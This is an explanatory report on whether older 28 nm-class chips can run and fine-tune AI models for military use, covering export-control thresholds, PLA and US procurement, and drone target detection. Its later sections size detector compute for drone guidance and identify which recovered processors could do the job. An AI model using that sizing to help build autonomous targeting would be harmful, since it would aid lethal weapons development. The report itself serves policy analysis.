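# Running and fine-tuning AI models on mature-node chips: military usefulness and the limits of training-only treaties

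## What are mature-node chips, and how does running a model differ from training one?

Mature-node chips are semiconductors made with older manufacturing processes, strictly those of 28 nanometres (nm) and above. They are used in cars, medical devices and fighter jets, and far more factories can make them than can make the processors in a modern AI data centre. Running an AI model, which engineers call inference, means using a model that has already been trained, and each use takes very little arithmetic compared with the training. One way to limit dangerous AI by treaty is to cap the computing power used for training, but such a cap doesn't restrict running models. If older chips can run and adapt existing models well enough for military work, a country could comply with the treaty and still benefit considerably from AI.

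### Process nodes

A process node is a generation of chip manufacturing process, named by a length in nanometres. A smaller number means a newer process with smaller transistors. The length used to correspond to the gate, the electrode that switches a transistor on and off, but it no longer does, so it is safer to read "7 nm" as the name of a generation than as a measurement. The CHIPS Program Office (2023), which handles chip-factory subsidies at the US Commerce Department, noted that on some highly advanced nodes the gate is longer than the node's name suggests.

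Chips made on older nodes fit fewer transistors into the same area, so they can do fewer multiplications at once. The machines that print circuits onto silicon can expose only about 858 square millimetres at a time, so a single piece of silicon (a die) normally stays below that size. Nvidia's V100, A100 and H100, three generations of data-centre AI chip, are all close to that limit, with dies of 814 to 826 mm². The V100, on a 12 nm process, has 21 billion transistors. The A100 has 54 billion at 7 nm, and the H100 has 80 billion on a process from the 5 nm family. The nearest comparison at 28 nm is Nvidia's largest graphics chip of 2015, which has 8 billion transistors on 601 mm². At that density, a die the size of the V100's would hold about 11 billion.

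Each operation on an older chip also takes more energy. Switching a transistor means charging and discharging a tiny capacitance, which takes energy roughly proportional to the capacitance times the square of the voltage. Bigger transistors and longer wires have more capacitance, and older processes run at higher voltages, around 0.9 volts at 28 nm against 0.75 at 5 nm. The voltage difference alone raises the energy per operation by a factor of about 1.4. All of that energy ends up as heat, which limits how fast a chip can run, how many chips fit in a rack, and whether one fits in a drone.

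Transistors also changed shape as they shrank, and the law relies on this change. At 28 nm, transistors are planar (flat). At smaller sizes, a flat transistor leaks current even when it is off, so manufacturers moved to the FinFET, in which current runs through a thin upright fin with the gate wrapped around three sides. Most switched at 16 or 14 nm. The V100's 12 nm process is a refined 16 nm process and also uses FinFETs.

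### Where the law draws its lines

Rhodium Group's *Thin Ice*, a study of Chinese chipmaking, compares two thresholds that US law sets on this scale. The 2023 rules under the CHIPS Act, the law that subsidizes US chip factories, define "legacy" chips as 28 nm or larger. The 2022 export controls treat logic chips, which do the computing, as leading-edge at 16/14 nm or below. Memory chips have separate thresholds. A draft treaty on advanced AI also uses 28 nm as a threshold.

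The CHIPS Act's definition of a legacy chip governs what subsidised companies may build in China and other countries of concern. The eCFR's *Legacy semiconductor*, the regulation's text as of June 2026, covers logic chips of the 28 nm generation or older with planar transistors. It excludes all FinFET chips and any chip with advanced three-dimensional packaging, in which pieces of silicon connect directly to one another. The packaging exclusion matters for AI because most data-centre AI chips have high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor. A 28 nm processor packaged with HBM would probably lose its legacy status. Some commenters asked for every planar chip of the same technology generation to count as legacy. The CHIPS Program Office refused, reasoning that a company could use an improved 28 nm process for the kind of expansion abroad that the Act was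 meant to stop.

The export-control cutoff has a more directly military purpose. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the first of these controls on 7 October 2022 to keep advanced AI computing away from China's armed forces, among others. Under the definition as revised in December 2024, a logic chip is "advanced-node" if its transistors are non-planar or if it comes from a node of 16/14 nm or less, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2024). A planar chip at 20 or 22 nm seems to be neither legacy nor advanced.

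Chips at 12 to 16 nm are therefore "older", since they stopped being the most advanced years ago, but they are not "mature" under the strict definition. Most measurements of language models on old hardware come from these chips. A good result on them does not carry over to 28 nm chips, which fit about half as many transistors in the same area.

The export rules treat a chip's node and its performance separately. The original controls required licences for chips above a performance threshold, which factories had trouble checking because a customer could understate a design's performance. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) added a test that a factory can apply at once. The rule presumes that any logic chip at 16/14 nm or below, or with non-planar transistors, is a restricted data-centre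 chip. A manufacturer can rebut the presumption if, for instance, a trusted packaging company attests that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The V100, with 21 billion, would pass, although the rule counts transistors by multiplying die area by the density the process allows, which might give a somewhat higher figure.

In November 2026 the Bureau narrowed these ways out with a new rule, which took effect on the 19th. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule leaves fewer options for chips from designers the Bureau has not approved or authorised, depending on where the designers or their parent companies are based. It quickly affected Chinese designers. The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), citing unnamed sources, reports that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC will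 halt some of their orders at 16 nm and smaller unless they get US licences. That leaves them mostly with 28 and 40 nm processes, and without HBM. They now have a practical need to know what 28 nm can do for AI, at least for chips they order from TSMC.

China's own factories are another source of mature-node chips. Rhodium Group put the country's share of world legacy-chip production at about 31 per cent at the end of 2023, up from 17 per cent in 2015, with the fastest growth at 20 to 40 nm. Much of this output is microcontrollers and power components, so the figure measures manufacturing capacity and is weak evidence about AI chips. Rhodium also notes that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC has made 7 nm phone processors with older lithography machines, so the boundary between "advanced" and "mature" equipment is unclear.

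### Known AI chips on the scale

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) defines an AI chip as any device that speeds up the training or running of machine-learning models. By that definition, AI chips range from 28 nm to the leading edge. The arithmetic speeds below are the makers' peak figures, in TFLOPS (trillions of operations on decimal numbers per second) at 16-bit precision, except for Google's chip, which works in 8-bit whole numbers.

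| Chip | Year | Process | Peak speed | Power limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's first TPU | 2015 | 28 nm | 92 trillion 8-bit operations per second | 75 W |
| Nvidia V100 | 2017 | 12 nm | 125 TFLOPS | 300 W |
| Nvidia T4 | 2018 | 12 nm | 65 TFLOPS | 70 W |
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 | 7 nm | 312 TFLOPS | 400 W |
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | TSMC 4N (5 nm family) | about 990 TFLOPS | 700 W |

Google built its first TPU only to run models and used it for services such as search and translation. The V100 was a training chip in its day, and OpenAI used V100s to train GPT-3.

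Dividing speed by power gives about 0.4 TFLOPS per watt for the V100 and 1.4 for the H100. But the T4, made on the same 12 nm process as the V100, comes out at 0.9. That figure is somewhat inflated, because a T4 under heavy load cannot hold its top clock speed within 70 watts. Some of the advantage over the V100 is real, though, since a chip that runs at lower speed and voltage wastes less energy. A chip's efficiency therefore depends on its design, within a range set by the node.

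### Training, fine-tuning and inference

A trained model is a large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, and anyone with a copy can run it or adapt it. Pre-training creates a language model's weights. The model predicts each next token (a piece of text about three quarters of an English word long) across trillions of tokens, and the training software repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. Fine-tuning continues training on a much smaller set of examples to fit the model to a task, such as sorting intercepted messages. Treaty texts call all training after pre-training "post-training". Running a model is called inference. The model takes in text and writes a reply, without any change to its weights.

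Engineers measure this work in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. Inference takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, because each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token. The software uses 2 for the same forward calculation, 2 to carry the error back from layer to layer, and 2 to compute how each parameter should change. Very long inputs require additional arithmetic, and in models that use only some of their parameters for each token, only the active ones count.

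Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text, about the size of a good open-weight model of 2024 (one whose weights anybody can download):

- Pre-training: 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP
- Writing a 1,000-token answer: 2 × (70 × 10⁹) × 1,000 = 1.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP

The pre-training run costs as much as 45 billion answers. Per token the difference is only a factor of three, and the rest comes from the number of tokens. At its peak speed a single V100 would need a little over a second of arithmetic for the answer and about 1,600 years for the pre-training. (Real chips fall well short of peak, and in writing text the usual limit is memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read the weights.)

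Older chips can also pre-train. Ten thousand V100s working at 40 per cent of their peak would finish this run in about five months, if the network between them kept up. Under a training cap, the treaty rules out such a run more than the hardware does. Fine-tuning the same model on 100 million tokens takes about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which is 150,000 times less than pre-training and would take one V100 four days at peak speed. The model would not fit in one V100's memory, so fine-tuning it would actually need several.

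The total computing used for inference grows with every request, though, and how fast it grows depends on the tasks. Suppose 100,000 military staff each request twenty 1,000-token answers a day. They would take about 60 years to use as much computing as the pre-training run did. If each of them instead gave an AI agent one long task a day, and the agent generated a million tokens while working on it, they would reach the same total in about 15 months. Neither figure includes the computing needed to process input text, which also takes 2 FLOP per parameter per token.

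Inference also works on a wider range of hardware than training does. CSET found that general-purpose processors, the main chips in ordinary servers, were mainly used to run existing models, not to train new ones. The Chinese cloud provider Alibaba advertised Intel server processors as an alternative to dedicated AI chips for inference, and Naver in South Korea replaced Nvidia chips with them for certain applications. Those Intel processors are made on processes newer than 12 nm, so these examples are not evidence about mature-node chips.

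### What would count as adequate

How much military AI a training-only treaty leaves untouched depends on whether running and adapting existing models is enough for what armed forces want, and whether older chips can do it.

The US government treats running advanced models, as well as training them, as a military concern. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the November rule, is meant to deny computing power for the "training or running" of advanced models, and lists weapons development and cyber-espionage among its reasons. It requires a licence when a data centre supplies companies from arms-embargoed countries with computing power equal to about 760 H100s or more. But this is a regulator's judgement about advanced chips and models, and much military AI may need neither.

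An older chip is adequate for a job if it meets four conditions. First, the model has to fit in memory. A model with 70 billion weights at 16 bits each takes up 140 gigabytes, and a V100 has at most 32, so the model needs at least five V100s, or fewer if its owner stores the weights with fewer bits. Second, the answers have to arrive in time, which means within a fraction of a second for a drone following a vehicle and perhaps by morning for a pile of captured documents. Third, the user has to be able to afford the hardware and electricity, and a defence ministry may be able to afford a price per answer that would ruin a company selling chatbots. Fourth, enough chips have to be available, from existing stocks or from factories that will take the order. Giving every staff officer an assistant is a much larger requirement than putting one old processor in each drone.

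## What do armed forces use AI for, and do they train the models themselves?

Armed forces use AI to find targets in images, translate and summarise documents, plan operations, practise cyberattacks and produce propaganda. They seldom train the language models they use. Instead, a company trains the model and the military runs it, sometimes after adapting it to its own data. The models that militaries and their contractors do train are mainly computer vision models, which recognise ships, vehicles or people and are usually far smaller than language models. Most of the public evidence comes from China's People's Liberation Army (PLA), which advertises many of its purchases, and from the US Defense Department, whose officials and suppliers have described its purchases.

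### What the Chinese military wants to buy

The PLA posts requests for proposals online, partly to attract companies that have never worked for it. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) covers more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024. The three CSET researchers picked these out of a larger set with keyword searches and an OpenAI language model, had the model translate them, and then read a large subset themselves, referring back to the Chinese text. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (McFaul and Bresnick, April 2026) uses three years of these documents to examine language models and chips.

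The requests show what units wanted but not whether anyone delivered a working product, and Probasco and colleagues make no claim about delivery. The collection leaves out classified purchases, and the researchers found no major weapons systems in it. Budgets are mostly small and deadlines are often three to six months, so many of the requests are probably for experiments. The researchers didn't count requests by task, since one request often covers several, so we can't tell which uses are most common. The work is hard to check because the originals are no longer online and the researchers don't cite them individually. However, the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, published in October 2025, provides some separate support. It reports dozens of PLA procurement documents from the previous six months that name models by the Chinese company DeepSeek.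 That is a small number for a site that carries about 25,000 notices a day.

Much of what the units wanted from DeepSeek was help with office and intelligence work. In August 2025 one unit asked for a system to translate, extract key information from texts, answer questions, draft documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. Other units wanted DeepSeek models to help command a group of unmanned vehicles, or to support propaganda and "psychological attack". A unit in Anhui Province wanted a cyber range (a closed network for practising attack and defence) that could connect to DeepSeek and other large models for "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". McFaul and Bresnick also found requests for models from Alibaba, which makes the Qwen series, and from iFlytek, which is best known for speech recognition, but they give no example of how the iFlytek models would be used.

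The 2023 and 2024 requests cover a wider range of uses, and many need no language model. Units wanted software to identify submarines from sonar, spot camouflaged people, and follow at least 350 vehicles at once. One wanted to control more than 80 aircraft simultaneously over distances of more than 200 miles. The requests also included translation from Ukrainian and a deepfake system that would draw on material in at least ten languages.

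Newer notices come from a joint investigation by two US House committees, reported in the Indian news agency IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026). In the earliest, from October 2024, the PLA wanted GLM models, made by the Chinese company Zhipu, on an office network where staff could adapt them. In May 2026 it asked for comments on a project in which DeepSeek, Qwen and two other model families would write software and run AI agents on an internal network with no internet connection. In July it wanted DeepSeek or Qwen to help write medical records and make clinical decisions. The committees identified no live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

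A unit that cannot send secret text to a company's data centre has to run the model on hardware inside its own network. Most of the chip requests that McFaul and Bresnick reviewed were also for equipment on the unit's own premises. So even when a civilian company did all the training, the military's own stock of chips limits how much it can use the model.

### The chips in the requests

In May 2025 a PLA research laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100s for research on electromagnetic and infrared modelling (presumably of how objects appear to radar and heat sensors) with two models, DeepSeek-70B and Qwen-32B. The laboratory can't have meant to create such a model from scratch, because sixteen H100s working at 40 per cent of their peak speed would need about 30 years to pre-train a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens. But sixteen H100s have far more memory than is needed just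 to run the two models. At 16 bits per parameter, the models' combined 102 billion parameters take up 204 gigabytes, while the chips have 80 gigabytes each, or 1,280 in total. The laboratory may have planned to fine-tune the models, or to run physics simulations on the same chips.

Another request, from July 2025, was for a server with Nvidia H20s to simulate a "demonstration and verification system". Nvidia slowed the H20 down to comply with US export rules. Its peak of 148 TFLOPS at 16-bit precision is a little above the V100's 125, but it reads its memory more than four times as fast.

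The request most relevant to older nodes came in July 2024, when a PLA unit sought 10 million core hours on a supercomputer and required a supplier that could provide V100s or A100s. The V100, a 12 nm chip, was seven years old by then, so at least one military buyer would still accept a chip from an older node. But McFaul and Bresnick don't say what the unit wanted to compute. Core hours usually measure work on ordinary processors, so the job may have been a physics simulation, with or without some AI. The request is therefore weak evidence that V100s are good enough for language models.

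Many requests also require Chinese technology. One of the largest contracts in the Jamestown Foundation's sample went to a company in Shanxi Province that builds its systems mainly on Huawei's Kunpeng processors and Ascend AI chips. PLA researchers say DeepSeek has cut the computing needed for advanced reasoning enough for less advanced Huawei chips to handle it. Huawei's main Ascend chips are made on processes of about 7 nm, so this claim doesn't show that chips from older nodes would be enough. Some of the technical claims in these Chinese papers are also doubtful. One paper describes DeepSeek as small enough for drones, but the full V3 and R1 models each have 671 billion parameters and take up hundreds of gigabytes, so the claim could be true only of DeepSeek's much smaller models. Researchers at the PLA's artillery and air defence academy wrote that R1 is too large for small autonomous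 platforms.

### What American forces run

The best-documented American system is Maven Smart System, Palantir software that puts data from satellites, drones, radar and documents on one map and helps officers choose targets. US forces used it to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

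Maven combines vision models with a language model. The vision models mark possible targets in satellite and drone video, and a government body, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, was responsible for producing them. The language model is Claude, which Anthropic trained and the military runs on classified networks through Palantir's software. Officers can use the combined system to list targets of a given type, such as radar stations, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command used Claude to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles.

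An anonymous official at the geospatial agency, quoted by CSIS from a book on Maven, said that vision models made targeting ten times faster and that language models added a fivefold increase, but gave no measurements. US Army exercises in 2023 and 2024 give better evidence of how much each kind of model contributes. About 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war. Palantir and Anthropic announced Claude's arrival on classified networks only in November 2024, so most of that gain probably came from the vision models and from having all the data in one place. An exercise is easier than a war, so the comparison overstates Maven's benefit, but it suggests that a military can get a lot out of AI before it has a good language model.

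For office work the Pentagon has a separate platform, GenAI.mil. In February 2026 OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced a custom version of ChatGPT for it. By July the platform had almost 1.7 million users, as Kelley (2026), in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, reported. It started with Google's Gemini, and in September the Pentagon opened versions of ChatGPT and Grok to 3 million military and civilian staff, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access...*

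A military that runs a company's model also depends on the company. In 2026 Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, which the Pentagon found it could not quickly replace. A PLA unit with a downloaded copy of DeepSeek or Qwen doesn't have this problem, because the developer cannot withdraw the copy or enforce conditions on its use.

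### Who did the training

Chinese military researchers train some models themselves, mostly small ones. Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents for *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (AsiaOne, 2026). Many describe distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another. Researchers in PLA Unit 96941, a military intelligence and cyber unit in Beijing, used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to summarise software code, then trained a Chinese model on the summaries so that it could work on secret code inside military networks.

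The table sorts the best-described cases by what the force itself did. Most of the PLA entries are requests or research papers and may never have led to a system in use.

| Force and task | Model | What the force did |
|---|---|---|
| US: marking objects in drone and satellite video | Vision models from a government agency (CSIS) | Trained or fine-tuned them |
| US: intelligence assessments, target lists | Anthropic's Claude (CSIS) | Ran it |
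| US: office work | Gemini, ChatGPT, Grok (Quiroz-Gutierrez) | Ran them |
| PLA: translation, drafting, flight paths | DeepSeek (McFaul and Bresnick) | Asked to run it |
| PLA: office network | Zhipu's GLM (IANS) | Asked to run and adapt it |
| PLA: writing software, running agents | DeepSeek, Qwen and two others (IANS) | Asked to run them offline |
| PLA: summarising secret code | A Chinese model (AsiaOne) | Trained it on GPT-3.5's output, probably from an existing model |
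| PLA: analysing video aboard drones | A shrunken vision model (AsiaOne) | Trained it by distillation |

None of the armed forces in these cases pre-trained a large language model. That fits McFaul and Bresnick's judgement that commercial laboratories, rather than the Chinese government, develop China's most capable models. Secret military projects could exist, but pre-training a large model takes thousands of chips and scarce engineers, and a ministry that can download a good model for free has little reason to do so.

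### Does China's military need Nvidia's chips?

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told CNN in July 2025 that the US government didn't have to worry about China's military using Nvidia's products. According to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang says China's military will avoid U.S. AI tech*, he said that China's military "simply can't rely on" US technology because Washington could cut off the supply at any time, and that China already has plenty of computing capacity in its own supercomputers. Huang is not a neutral source, because Nvidia wants to sell chips in China.

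The procurement documents count against the first reason. McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of requests from 2023 to 2026 for advanced American AI hardware. Many units ask for Nvidia chips even though, as Huang rightly says, reliance on American hardware worries Beijing. That worry is presumably why so many requests specify Chinese products. How many chips the units received is unknown.

It is harder to tell whether the PLA needs these chips. A laboratory that asks for H100s probably wants the best chip it thinks it can get, so its request doesn't show the slowest chip it could have used. Huang's second reason doesn't show whether older nodes would be enough either, since China could do without Nvidia entirely and still depend on 7 nm chips from its own factories.

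In the June essay *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, Bresnick (2026) argues that combining sensor feeds, training and running language models, and supporting commanders' decisions all require advanced computing, and that a shortage of it may keep the PLA from using AI widely. Bresnick grants that several applications, particularly in computer vision, don't necessarily require advanced chips, so stricter export controls would not stop all Chinese military AI.

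The exception for vision is plausible, and Bresnick has no obvious motive for conceding it. The essay's other claims are less certain, because it doesn't define "advanced" or give measurements, and its categories are broad. Within "decision support", for example, one of Maven's functions ranks the aircraft available for a strike by distance, fuel and time to target, which any laptop could do. Another uses a language model to look for patterns in thousands of detections, which takes far more computing. Sensor fusion also ranges from matching two radar tracks to combining hundreds of video feeds.

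CSIS's *Blocking China's Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security*, by Gregory Allen, makes an older argument on Bresnick's side. Soon after Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind Maven Smart System, began in 2017, it found that ordinary military computers were unsuited to AI and had to buy large numbers of specialised chips. Allen concludes that an army without AI chips has no AI. This is a good case that militaries need specialised chips, but a much weaker one that the chips have to be new. Nvidia sold no data-centre chip on a process newer than 12 nm until the A100 came out in 2020, so if Maven bought Nvidia's chips, as Allen indicates, its early vision work ran on what are now older nodes. The PLA's purchases were similar. CSET could identify 97 AI chips in 24 Chinese military contracts from 2020, nearly all designed by Nvidia, Xilinx, Intel or Microsemi, and Microsemi's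 programmable chips were 28 nm or older.

### Frontier models and frontier chips

People on both sides of this dispute tend to conflate the claim that armies need frontier models (the most capable at a given time) with the claim that they need frontier chips. McFaul and Bresnick, for example, argue that the PLA uses DeepSeek's models, that DeepSeek trained them on American-designed chips, and that restricting those chips will therefore hold the PLA back. This makes sense for future models, since a laboratory with fewer chips will probably produce its next model later. But it has no bearing on which chips the PLA needs to run the DeepSeek models it already has.

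How much a frontier model helps depends on the task. The laboratory that ordered the H100s was satisfied with models of 70 and 32 billion parameters, well short of the best available in 2025. Such models are probably also good enough for translating documents and filling in medical records. A better model matters more in cyberattack, where even a slight improvement may reveal a way into a network that a weaker model misses. But even there, armed forces may be able to wait for open-weight models to catch up. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) notes that in September an American developer rated Zhipu's newest open-weight model as comparable to Claude Mythos Preview at building complete cyber exploits. Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The Pentagon's preference for the latest models is weak evidence that it needs them, since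 nothing forces it to use weaker ones.

A large model will run on old chips if its owner has enough of them, though each chip serves fewer users than a new one would. Bresnick expects a shortage of computing power to limit the PLA. A drone's vision model may be tiny compared with DeepSeek and still benefit from a new chip, because the drone has only a few watts to spare, while a translation server can draw as much power as the base will supply.

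## Can target recognition and drone guidance run on older chips?

Older chips can run the image models that help a drone or missile recognise a target and steer towards it. A small model working on live video needs about half a trillion operations per second, and in 2017 Nvidia began selling a 16 nm module that can do more than twice that. Designers still tend to choose newer modules, which are cheap and let a weapon detect targets from further away. A 28 nm chip could probably run such a model too, but there is no confirmed public case of one doing so in a fielded weapon.

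### What a detector does with each frame

An object detector marks the objects in a frame of video. Detectors small enough for a drone are usually convolutional neural networks. The software shrinks the frame to a fixed size, often 640 × 640 pixels. The network slides small grids of weights across the picture, multiplies each weight by the value beneath it and adds up the results. Early layers pick out edges and patches of colour, and later layers combine these into wheels, hulls or people. The network outputs a list of boxes, each with a category such as "truck" and a confidence score. A tracker links the boxes from one frame to the next, and the guidance software steers the drone to keep the chosen box centred in the view.

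One detector in military use is YOLOv5, which anyone can download. It reportedly runs on the V2U, a Russian attack drone, according to Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*. YOLOv5 comes in several sizes, and it isn't clear which one the V2U has. The small version has 7.2 million weights, about ten thousand times fewer than a 70-billion-parameter language model. It uses each weight more than a thousand times per frame, at different places in the picture, so a 640 × 640 frame takes about 16.5 billion operations. At 30 frames per second:

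16.5 × 10⁹ × 30 ≈ 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP per second, or 0.5 TFLOPS

Nvidia rates its 16 nm module, the Jetson TX2, at 1.3 TFLOPS. If the software reaches a third of that peak, the module can run the small YOLOv5 detector at about 27 frames per second. Newer detectors need less computation. The smallest YOLO11 model, from 2024, takes 6.5 billion operations per frame and is slightly more accurate on the standard test. Memory is hardly a constraint, since the small YOLOv5's weights take only 14 megabytes at 16 bits each.

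### Processors in recovered weapons

Ukraine takes Russian weapons apart and publishes lists of their components, so much more is public about Russian hardware than about Ukrainian hardware. In January 2026, Bondar counted 465 processors in the official database that came from drones and could in theory run AI software. Some of them may only handle the radio or the motors, so 465 is an upper limit on the number used for AI.

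The newest are Nvidia's Jetson Orin modules, small computers for robots with a main chip that Samsung makes at 8 nm. Investigators found them in the V2U and in an upgraded Shahed-136 attack drone (War & Sanctions database, *Shahed-136 (GERAN-2) MS001*, 2025). Another was in the S-71M cruise missile. Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *War&Sanctions* (2026) says only that this find "may indicate" the use of AI. OODA Loop's *Ukraine says Nvidia Jetson gear found in Russian S-71M missile* identifies the module as an Orin NX with 16 gigabytes of memory.

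The 16 nm TX2 has been found in two Russian drones. Faragasso's *Russian Lancet-3 Kamikaze Drone Filled with Foreign Parts* reports one in the Lancet-3, a loitering munition (a drone that can circle before it dives on a target), and Bondar lists another in the ZALA 421-16E reconnaissance drone. Sundries' *Russian kamikaze drone "Lancet" equipped with NVIDIA Jetson TX2 computer* reports that the Lancet also had a Zynq chip from the American company Xilinx. Xilinx has sold Zynq chips made on both 28 and 16 nm processes, so the name alone doesn't show which process was used.

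Investigators have also found 28 nm parts, but their purpose is uncertain. War & Sanctions' *Geran-3 UAV* (2025) lists a Raspberry Pi 4, a hobbyist's computer, on the drone's "tracker board", which could be a visual tracker or just a device that reports the drone's position. Litnarovych's *British Raspberry Pi Found Powering Russia's Geran Strike Drone Despite Sanctions*, citing a Telegram channel linked to Ukraine's armed forces, reports that Raspberry Pis in the related Geran-2 handle telemetry and other onboard electronics. War & Sanctions' *UAV "Fenix"* (2024) lists a 28 nm Zynq without giving its role. Hackaday's *Teardown of a Shahed 136 Gimbaled Camera* (2026) describes two boards with Xilinx Artix-7 chips, also 28 nm, and guesses that one of the boards does machine vision. The Artix-7 is a field-programmable chip, whose circuits an engineer can reconfigure after manufacture. The Orlan-10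 reconnaissance drone has an older field-programmable chip, the 45 nm Spartan-6, in its targeting system.

| Processor | Process | Approximate peak per second | Found in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson Orin NX 16GB | 8 nm | 50 trillion 8-bit operations | S-71M missile |
| Jetson Orin Nano | 8 nm | 20 trillion 8-bit operations | Shahed-136 MS001 |
| Jetson TX2 | 16 nm | 1.3 TFLOPS at 16 bits | Lancet-3, ZALA 421-16E |
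| Raspberry Pi 5 | 16 nm | 0.15 TFLOPS at 32 bits | Molniya-2R |
| Raspberry Pi 4 | 28 nm | 0.05 TFLOPS at 32 bits | Geran-3 |
| Xilinx Artix-7 | 28 nm | Up to 0.9 trillion whole-number operations, depending on the version | Shahed-136 camera |
| Xilinx Zynq XC7Z010 | 28 nm | Under 0.1 trillion whole-number operations | Fenix |

Nvidia advertises twice these speeds for the Orin modules, but the higher figures assume that half of a model's weights are zero. ArmyInform's *Enemy adapted the "Molniya" drone for Aerial Reconnaissance* (2025) reports that the Molniya-2R, a reconnaissance drone, carries a Raspberry Pi 5.

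### Jobs that older chips can handle

The easiest task is following a target that a person has already picked. Basic versions of the Molniya, a Russian attack drone made of foam and plywood, do this. Bondar describes how the operator locks on to a target and the software then follows a moving object that stands out from its background. The software does not identify what kind of object it is following. If jamming cuts the radio link, the drone continues its attack. The first Molniyas reportedly cost about $300 each. Russia launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s in September 2025, compared with roughly 400 Lancet drones.

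This kind of guidance is much older than modern AI. The American Maverick missile homed on contrast in a television picture in 1972. A modern tracker might compare a patch of 64 × 64 pixels with the previous frame, which takes under a million operations. The small YOLOv5 needs more than 10,000 times as many. Any processor in the table could run this tracker.

Recognising an object takes a detector, and the TX2 is fast enough to run a small one. Some evidence suggests that the Lancet's TX2 mostly assists a human operator, though Faragasso credits it with letting the drone seek and track objects autonomously. ArmyInform's *Ukraine's Military Intelligence Releases Detailed Information on Russian Loitering Munitions* (2026) says an operator guides the Lancet in real time and that Russia is still trying to add autonomous targeting. Ukrainian specialists who watched footage of a Lancet strike on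 a naval drone told Bondar's team that a person was probably steering the Lancet to the end.

At 28 nm, the answer depends on the chip's design. A Raspberry Pi 4 could run the small YOLOv5 on at most three frames per second, and a drone flying at 110 km/h, the Lancet's advertised top speed, covers 10 metres between frames at that rate. The smallest YOLOv5, on images of 320 × 320 pixels, would run at perhaps 14 frames per second but miss more objects. Chips built for neural networks, such as Google's first TPU, do far better on the same node. A chip a tenth as fast as that TPU would still be about 18 times as fast as the small YOLOv5 needs, and would use perhaps 8 watts. Mobileye's EyeQ4, a 28 nm chip for car cameras, does about 2.5 trillion operations per second on roughly 3 watts. Neither chip is a weapon part, but cars and drones have the similar task of finding vehicles and people in live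 video.

Some weapons also navigate by camera, which helps when jamming blocks satellite navigation. According to Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone*, the V2U presumably compares its camera images with stored photographs of the terrain. Tomahawk cruise missiles used a simpler version of this method in the 1991 Gulf War, on processors far older than any in the table.

### Why designers choose newer chips

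A faster chip lets a drone recognise targets from further away. Suppose a camera has a 60-degree field of view and the detector needs a vehicle 5 metres long to span about 12 pixels. In an image 640 pixels wide, that happens at about 230 metres, which leaves less than 8 seconds at 110 km/h. Doubling the image's width and height doubles the distance but quadruples the arithmetic, to about 2 TFLOPS for the small YOLOv5. That is beyond the TX2 and easy for an Orin. (A zoom lens also extends the range, but the drone then sees less of the ground.)

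Extra sensors require more computation. The upgraded Shahed has a thermal imager as well as its Orin, according to a Ukrainian general cited in Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin*. Running the same detector on a second video stream doubles the computation. A larger model can increase it more than tenfold, since the biggest standard YOLOv5 needs about 6 TFLOPS at 30 frames per second.

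Powering a computing module adds little battery weight to a drone on a one-way flight. A module drawing 15 watts for 25 minutes, about the time a Lancet needs to fly 40 kilometres, uses about 6 watt-hours, or around 30 grams of battery, compared with a warhead of 1 to 3 kilograms. On a reconnaissance drone that stays up for two hours, the same module needs about 150 grams of battery, and a less efficient chip could need several times as much.

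Designers have little financial reason to use an older module. Nvidia cut the price of the Orin Nano developer kit to $249 in December 2024. Western manufacturers use the Orin too, and the American company AeroVironment has put one in its VAPOR drone. Finding an Orin in a weapon's wreckage is therefore weak evidence that the weapon needed an 8 nm chip.

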